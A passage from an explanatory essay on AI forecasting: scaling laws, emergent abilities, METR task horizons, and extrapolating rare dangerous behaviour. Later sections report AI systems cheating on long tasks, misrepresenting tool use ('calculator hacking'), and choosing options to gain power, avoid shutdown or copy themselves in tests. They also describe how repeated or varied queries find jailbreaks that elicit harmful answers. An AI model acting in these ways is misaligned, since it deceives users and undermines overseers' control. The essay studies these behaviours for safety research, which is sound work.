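On these assumptions, Delphi's headline forecast is still very good, getting about 98% of the change in loss right. The last row shows why errors given as percentages of total loss can mislead, since a forecaster who expected no improvement from 300 times the compute would have been only 11% off. The particle-physics forecasts had an average error of 0.26% and a worst error of 0.66%, but nobody can say how impressive that is without comparing those errors with the change in loss too.

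The small error on the largest Delphi run may also have been partly luck. It was 0.2% on a loss of 2.3, or about 0.005 nats. Marin's average error over the seven large runs was much higher, at 0.018 nats, even though six of those seven were shorter extrapolations.

Marin's other forecasts have been less exact. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token (here 16 billion out of 129 billion). Marin had recorded a forecast of 2.252 for the loss, and the finished model's loss was lower. That is good news for the people who trained it, but the forecast was still wrong, and for safety, a model that is stronger than expected is more worrying than one that is weaker.

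A still larger model, with 535 billion parameters, was a harder test. Marin fitted a law to four smaller runs and used it to predict the loss at each stage of training. Li and Liu found that the law missed by 0.058 nats on average over 14 measurements, the last taken 14.6% of the way through training. Their own recorded forecast, which also used the first five measurements from the large run, missed by 0.022 nats. When they gave their tool only the four smaller runs, it did worse than Marin's law. Most of the advantage therefore came from using measurements from the large run, which aren't available before it starts. The public log marked the run as crashed on 24 September, before anyone could test a forecast of its final loss.

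### Wrong advice from a good curve

The best-known failure of scaling laws is the advice on model size that Kaplan's group gave and Hoffmann's group revised. The gap between the two rules widens with compute. When compute increases a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model 166 times as large and Hoffmann's makes it 32 times as large, a fivefold difference.

Later researchers proposed other causes besides the one Hoffmann's group had identified. Mlodozeniec and Frei list differences in how the groups counted operations and parameters, in how long the learning rate took to rise at the start of training, and in whether researchers retuned settings for each model size. When Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann's paper in 2024, they found that one of its published fits matched the reconstructed data poorly. Its error bars were also implausibly narrow, because the fitting program had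 stopped too early. The paper's advice about the ratio of text to model size still held up fairly well.

This kind of mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule could have fitted a curve to a series of oversized models and accurately forecast the loss of the next one. With each success, the developer would have grown more confident in the curve without learning that a smaller model trained on more text would do better. A loss forecast therefore applies only to one way of building models, and somebody with a better recipe could achieve a lower loss with the same compute.

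Training recipes can also become less stable as models get larger. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to a 32-billion-parameter model, training went broadly as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more sudden jumps in the loss than the team had seen before.

### Bends that the data can't reveal

The basic law draws the avoidable loss as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Some measured curves bend. In 2023 Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" scaling laws to describe them, in which one straight stretch passes smoothly into another. With a single bend, the avoidable loss is

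aC^(−b) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here d is the compute at which the bend occurs, g is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the bend is. When C is far below d, the second factor is almost exactly 1, so the formula reduces to the ordinary law.

That makes a bend very hard to detect in advance. Suppose b is 0.05, g is −0.05 and f is 0.5, so that extra compute stops helping beyond the bend. At a tenth of the compute where the bend occurs, the avoidable loss is only 0.025% above the straight line. Changing only a run's random starting values would probably shift the loss by more than that. Researchers whose largest run used that much compute would have no reason to doubt the line. At a thousand times that run's compute, the avoidable loss would be 26% higher than they forecast. With a bend of the same size in the other direction, it would be 21% lower than forecast, and the model would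 be more capable than they had planned for.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. It can also describe curves that fall and then rise, as happens when a model starts to memorise a small dataset. Across the tasks tested, it extrapolated considerably better than earlier formulas. But every bend adds at least three constants to estimate, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that good fits disagreed widely even with only five constants in total. The extra flexibility helps once the data include the beginning of a bend, but before that it mostly adds ways for the prediction to be wrong.

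Researchers haven't settled on the shape of the ordinary curve either. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits models of up to 4 billion parameters with a surface that curves slightly on logarithmic axes. On 24 larger models, the surface's average error was 0.79%, against 1.34% for a power law. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. Li and Maddison, in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, allow the batch size (the amount of data behind each parameter update) to vary, and report better projections than Hoffmann's law at up to a thousand times the compute. These methods mostly improve already decent forecasts by a percent or so.

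Changing the training conditions can increase forecast error much more than choosing a slightly worse curve, so distance in compute alone is a poor guide to how large the error will be. Bryant and Liu refitted Hoffmann's formula to several collections of language-model runs, each time holding back roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute. The typical error was about 2% on the original data from Hoffmann's group, about 9% on runs that repeated their training text, and about 10% on runs that imitated Kaplan's learning-rate schedule.

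### What the successful forecasts kept the same

All the accurate forecasts predicted average loss on test text that the small models had also been tested on, and each stayed within one training recipe. Li and Liu's results show how much it helps to know one part of the recipe, the mix of training data. They used another group's records of training models of 14 sizes on each of 25 data mixes. Their tool learned from the smaller models and then predicted the final loss of the largest. Its average error was 0.018 when it was given the name of the data mix and 0.112 when it wasn't. Even with the name, the tool was predicting only for mixes it had already seen at smaller sizes. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) states more generally that a standard scaling law applies only to the training distribution used to fit it.

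These forecasts mainly test greater capability, one of the five ways to leave the measured regime, and they test it through compute. Lower loss usually goes with more ability, but Marin needed a second step and other people's models to predict scores from loss. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer. Neither Delphi's loss forecast nor OpenAI's covers those gains.

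The Delphi runs are at best a mild test of prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Li and Liu scored them on Paloma, a collection of text from many sources, so the test text wasn't simply a sample of the training mix. But the small models were scored on Paloma too, so forecasters knew how performance on it was changing. And because the Delphi models only continue text, their loss curve doesn't test prediction in agentic settings or in situations where a model could really cause a catastrophe.

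A forecast of average loss can also be accurate and still miss an important change in the model. Suppose a new ability affects one token in 100,000, and a larger model gives the correct token there a probability of 99% where a smaller one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.000046. A forecast error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.3 is a hundred times larger. The model could gain such an ability, or lose a safe behavior that matters just as rarely, and a forecast as good as Delphi's would still look correct.

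## Do predictions survive when models gain new capabilities?

Researchers can't tell from a loss forecast which abilities a model will gain, so they have also tried to forecast scores on particular tasks. These scores have been much harder to predict than loss, partly because some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

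A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum that is wrong by one digit, so a model that is nearly right scores no better than one that is far off. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), 25 of the 29 scoring methods they examined showed steady improvement with no jump. They also produced a jump on purpose by applying a strict scoring rule to image models, for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities.

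For example, suppose a task has ten independent steps, a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and the score counts only attempts with all ten right. The score is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, the chance of getting every step right rises from 11% to 60%. Somebody who measured the individual steps would see no sudden change and could work out in advance when the overall score would climb. Schaeffer concluded that if AI as capable as people emerges, we should be able to predict it.

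This helps forecasters, but it isn't very reassuring when the harm depends on full success. Suppose the ten steps make up an attack on a power company's network. An attack that fails at the ninth step causes no blackout, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the damage. Out of 100 attacks, the number that cause a blackout rises from 11 to 60, whichever metric researchers use.

To predict that rise, defenders would need to know the ten steps, test models on each one and forecast the accuracy closely. Small errors in the forecast compound over longer tasks. If defenders expect 95% accuracy per step and the model achieves 97%, it completes 74% of ten-step tasks instead of 60%. On hundred-step tasks, it succeeds 4.8% of the time instead of 0.6%, or eight times as often. An attacker who can retry unnoticed also doesn't need a model that has reached the steep part of the curve. If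 each attempt has an 11% chance of success, 20 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one works.

### How often test scores follow a curve

Many researchers try to get from loss to abilities with a downstream scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score on a task from its loss on ordinary text. A common version is

y = a·exp(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often laws of this type fit. They went back to an earlier study of 46 standard tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, bounced around, or showed no trend.

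The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a reading comprehension test. One collection seemed to give better scores at a given loss when they measured loss on general web text, but the other seemed better when they measured it on program code.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both tested, and the groups' trends visibly differed on three. On a set of common-sense questions, one group's scores changed direction as models improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, and their setups differed in other details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too similar to reveal the one seen across the other group's wider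 range.

The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so we shouldn't treat it as the share of all abilities that people can predict. The yes-or-no example also suggests that some irregular results would look regular with better data. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may solve the problem, and that a gentler metric removes a jump in some cases but not others. Still, their result limits what anyone can infer from smooth loss curves, or from the smooth curves researchers get by averaging many tasks. A developer worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability, which may be among the irregular ones.

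Two methods from 2026 reduce the error considerably. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict scores instead of choosing a formula. The network learned from the records of 144 training runs, which showed how scores on 66 tasks had developed. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted scores in the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula was off by 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true later losses, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

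The formula's error was about four times as high on model families with different data, sizes and designs as on repeats of familiar runs. The network did better when the training setup changed, and its uncertainty estimates were also useful, since its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time. About nine tenths of its advantage came from learning flexibly from past score curves, and the rest from using the loss on individual words instead of the average. But the network needs data from part of the run, so developers can't use it to predict problems before training begins. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, where a model picks from a list of answers.

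Forecasting with hints, which worked well for Delphi's maths score, needs no data from the large run. Van Adrichem and colleagues show a model part of a worked solution, or the solution with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and adding help has much the same effect as using a larger model. They can therefore fit accuracy as a single function of model size and help, then use it to predict how a large model will score with no help.

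This cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three hard benchmarks. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted that a larger model would solve nearly 100% of a set of competition maths problems. The larger model solved 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. In a version of the method that mixes in a stronger model's suggestions, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the forecasters used only one run at each size.

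Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that safety teams will use such laws to anticipate dangerous capabilities, but they haven't yet tried hints on safety tests. Hints seem feasible for an attack that experts already know how to carry out, since the experts could show a model the first few steps. Hints are much harder to produce for an ability no person or model has, because nobody can write the worked solution they come from.

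### The length of task an agent can finish

Probably the best-known capability trend concerns the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve of each agent's success against the human time and finds the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon. The human time indicates how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

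Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the best model of early 2025 at around 50 minutes. On that trend, the best model's horizon would have been a little under three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is well above the old trend, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed some of the tasks in the meantime.

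A prediction in March 2025 that task length would keep growing exponentially was right, but a prediction that it would double every seven months was wrong by a factor of about four within a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time in METR's more recent fit, for models since 2023, as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. That is about a sevenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time. There was a hint of this in the original data. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR mentioned in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, but it had only six data points.

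METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The exponential trend has continued on tasks that a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

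The measurement problems affect the individual horizons more than the trend. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the tasks used there are that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating also inflates the scores. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

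Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The length of tasks AI can do, measured in human time, could double steadily even if the models' rate of improvement changes.

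METR's records also show a limit of the ten-step calculation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, tasks of similar length would be about equally hard for it. A horizon is therefore a fair summary of performance across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to any single task, such as a particular kind of cyberattack.

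### When the recipe changes

Scaling laws describe models trained with a fixed recipe, but companies change the recipe with almost every model. Around 2024 they began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the developer rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to about the same time. Growth in the best score on its capability index, which pools many benchmarks, became 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's trend became 40% faster that October.

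Loss on ordinary text misses these gains, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

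| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3. Even with a perfect forecast of all four losses, someone ranking the models by loss would have got the order of their scores wrong.

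Kaplan also writes that better methods, rather than more compute, have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a serious problem for forecasting capability from compute, because a curve fitted under one training method can predict exactly what more compute would do and still leave out the main cause of progress.

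A compute curve fitted to an old training recipe leaves out the large gains from better recipes. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If a company kept its compute constant for two years, the old curve would predict no improvement, but at that rate its new model would match an old-recipe model trained with 36 times the compute.

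Small experiments may not reveal these improvements in advance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate. They tested only pretraining, which explains part of the gap. Another part may come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tried such a design only in small runs might reasonably discard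 it.

Even loss, the most predictable quantity, becomes unpredictable once the training recipe can change. OpenAI has published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the four-year trend in the loss of released models would have badly underestimated the 2026 models.

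Outsiders often can't find out what changed. When Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend, the company credited human research and kept the details secret, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information, but anyone forecasting the next model from public data has to guess whether another such advance is coming.

AI systems now contribute to the recipe too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much they speed up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for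 most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If better models produce better recipes faster, the pace of progress depends on the capabilities that people are trying to forecast. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) points out that simply extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation rests on a much shorter record than the trends it would replace.

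### Forecasters who changed their minds

Well-informed people have found capabilities hard to extrapolate. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a central range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous best of five. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low.

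The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, made larger revisions. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

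Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

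Nobody can check yet whether the new dates are right, but these revisions show that people who study the trends full time can move their forecasts by years in a few months. The errors don't all go in the same direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours.

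### Which findings carry over?

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued that future AI systems will differ in kind from current ones, so people shouldn't simply extend current trends. He also argued that experimental findings often hold across such changes in kind, which seems to conflict with his first claim.

Steinhardt supported the first claim with examples in which more of something familiar led to something new. Cheap storage made it practical for computers to learn translation from millions of sentences. More computing power made deep networks better than simpler methods that had beaten them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to do tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them to. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training problems while failing on new ones, then solves the new ones almost perfectly after perhaps a thousand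 times as much training. Steinhardt added that such breaks from earlier trends had been coming more often, which was itself a trend. Events since then mostly support him. Reasoning models, for example, were a change in kind, and they broke the trends in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons.

His second claim concerns predictions based on general weaknesses of networks. A finding of this sort might still apply to GPT-3, even though it would have been a mistake to extend GPT-2's translation scores in a straight line. He offered three such findings, and there is now evidence on each.

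Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in image classifiers in 2013, and Steinhardt correctly expected them to persist in later systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models against jailbreaks and similar attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Steinhardt also expected the main remedy to remain adversarial training, which means training a network on the attacks. That prediction has been less accurate, since companies now also rely on separate filters that screen prompts and answers.

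On data efficiency, he found that networks with more general training need fewer examples of each new task. Later results point in the same direction. METR generally gives its agents the same instructions as its human testers, and the tasks agents can complete from those instructions have grown from minutes to hours long. It is hard to know how much of this is due to general training, because companies also use reinforcement learning on many programming and maths problems. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement, where developers can't easily check answers and so have less to train on. That gap should be smaller if a few examples were enough for every task.

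Steinhardt made a looser prediction about unfamiliar inputs. On a scale from 0 (random behavior) to 10 (exactly the intended behavior), he put networks at about 8, provided they are already good at the task and have been trained on varied data. The forecasting network that Hu and colleagues built gives this view a little support. It learned only from models of up to a billion parameters with one basic design, yet it gave useful forecasts for models of up to 12 billion and for one with a substantially different design. METR's results are more mixed, and suggest that 8 is about right for some kinds of work but too high for others. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested do worse on messier tasks.

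The findings that survived best are less precise than a scaling law. The finding that networks have adversarial examples has held for more than a decade, but a developer can't use it to predict how often a particular attack will work on next year's model. Steinhardt compared these findings with findings in biology, where researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria discovered mechanisms that also apply to people. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about people, whereas aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

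Steinhardt agreed that measurements would stop being reliable for a deceptive AI much smarter than people, because it could distort the results. He thought developers have to use what they learn from weaker models to avoid ever training such an AI, since it would be too late to study one once they had it.

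## Can dangerous behaviour itself be extrapolated?

Loss and benchmark scores are averages, and an average can stay the same while the worst cases change completely. Suppose two chatbots each comply with one in every 10,000 requests for dangerous instructions. The first is equally likely to comply however the request is worded. The second always complies with one wording out of 10,000 and always refuses the rest. Anyone who finds that wording can get dangerous instructions from the second chatbot every time, and can share the wording with others.

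Some researchers therefore measure dangerous behaviour itself and try to extrapolate it. Their results bear directly on the claim that safety questions lie outside the measured regime.

### What a clean test rules out

The simplest method is to run many tests and count the failures. If there are no failures in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

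Ten thousand trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate. A rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure. The limit also holds only if the uses resemble the trials. Ten thousand clean answers to chemistry questions in English put no limit on how often the model fails when somebody asks in Welsh or gives it control of a server.

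Asking each question once also hides failures, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 random answers were drawn for each. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference that the single-answer test did not reveal.

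Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

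The correction can only count harmful answers that the altered model produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the alteration brings out one kind of failure but not another that the original model is prone to, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a single sample will make it far too high.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before checking how often it misbehaved in real use. Across three releases, two of them analysed in retrospect, the forecasts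 were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35, about 21 times as high.

Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation beat the no-change forecast on only three of those, probably because it was itself biased. It beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 rates that changed more, where a forecast was needed.

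Williams and colleagues also point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

### Forecasting from near misses

A forecaster can learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to do this. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond to that query with the behaviour in question. If a tester tries each query once, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will almost certainly count as a pass, and so will one with a probability of 0.0001%, although the first is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

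The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, since most of the danger usually comes from the top of the list. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. In a test of 900 queries, about one query in 900 scores as high as the best one. To forecast the worst query among 90,000, they extend the line until the share is one in 90,000 and read off the score. In terms of probabilities, the line amounts to a power law:

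−log Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, and c and k come from the fitted line. The formula has the same form as the early scaling laws for loss, with the number of queries in place of compute.

Suppose that sending ten times more queries halves the negative log of the highest probability that any one query elicits a dangerous behaviour, which is the same as taking that probability's square root. If the most effective of 900 queries works 1% of the time, the most effective of 9,000 will work 10% of the time, and the most effective of 90,000 will work 32% of the time. A developer who saw only the first figure might think the model fairly safe. The formula also sets no limit below 100%, so it implies that anyone who sends enough queries will eventually find one that nearly always works. That can't be true of every behaviour, since a model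 may lack the knowledge to produce some of them.

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Just as averages of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve, maximums tend, under fairly general conditions, toward one of three other curves. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives exactly this line. The theory doesn't settle which of the three applies to language models, so the case for the line is mostly that it fits the data. An appendix to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also supports choosing the Gumbel with an analogy: sending more queries is a bit like searching harder for the worst one, and scaling laws show that more optimisation changes loss by a power law.

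Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance and several Claude models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have missed by very large margins, because even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to be off by a factor of about 3,000 on average to produce the overall error.

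The fitted line still beat a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line, and underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions. They gave a Claude model many different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. But the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no instruction in the small test had raised the probability of a bad choice above 50%, which is when a developer most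 needs a forecast. They add that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, and it may, but nobody has measured whether it does over that range.

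Each forecast also applies to one finished model and one distribution of queries. Only the number of queries changes between test and deployment. A developer who trains a new model has to measure again, and the forecast doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses or customers who find new uses for the model.

### Where power laws in repeated attempts come from

A related power law appears with repeated attempts. When a model gets k attempts at each of a set of maths problems, or an attacker gets k attempts at each of a set of forbidden requests, the negative log of the average success rate often falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd. If each attempt at a problem or request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k,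 which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. They confirmed that individual problems and requests do follow this exponential pattern.

The power law comes from averaging over requests with very different success rates. The table compares two made-up sets of requests, both with an average success rate of 50% per attempt.

| Attempts at each request | Share still refused if every request has a 50% success rate | Share still refused if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
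|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically none | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

The share in the last column is exactly 1/(k + 1), so for large k it falls as a power law with an exponent of 1. The easy requests succeed within a few attempts. After that, nearly all the remaining refusals come from requests with success rates close to zero, so the average falls only as fast as those requests succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that an average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) close to zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

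A forecaster who knows the mechanism can also predict when the power law will fail. Attackers' success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained this exception by finding that every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no near-zero success rates to slow the rise in the average. They could also estimate the power law's exponent from the distribution of success rates, using far fewer attempts than an ordinary curve fit needs.

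The method can't directly measure the very low success rates that safety researchers would most like to know. After 10,000 failed attempts, a request that works one time in a million looks the same as one that never works. The estimator counts the requests with no observed successes and assumes that their rates follow the same curve as the rates it can measure. That is reasonable for forecasting an average, but an estimate for a single catastrophic request would come almost entirely from the assumed curve.

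### When the dangerous kind of query is missing

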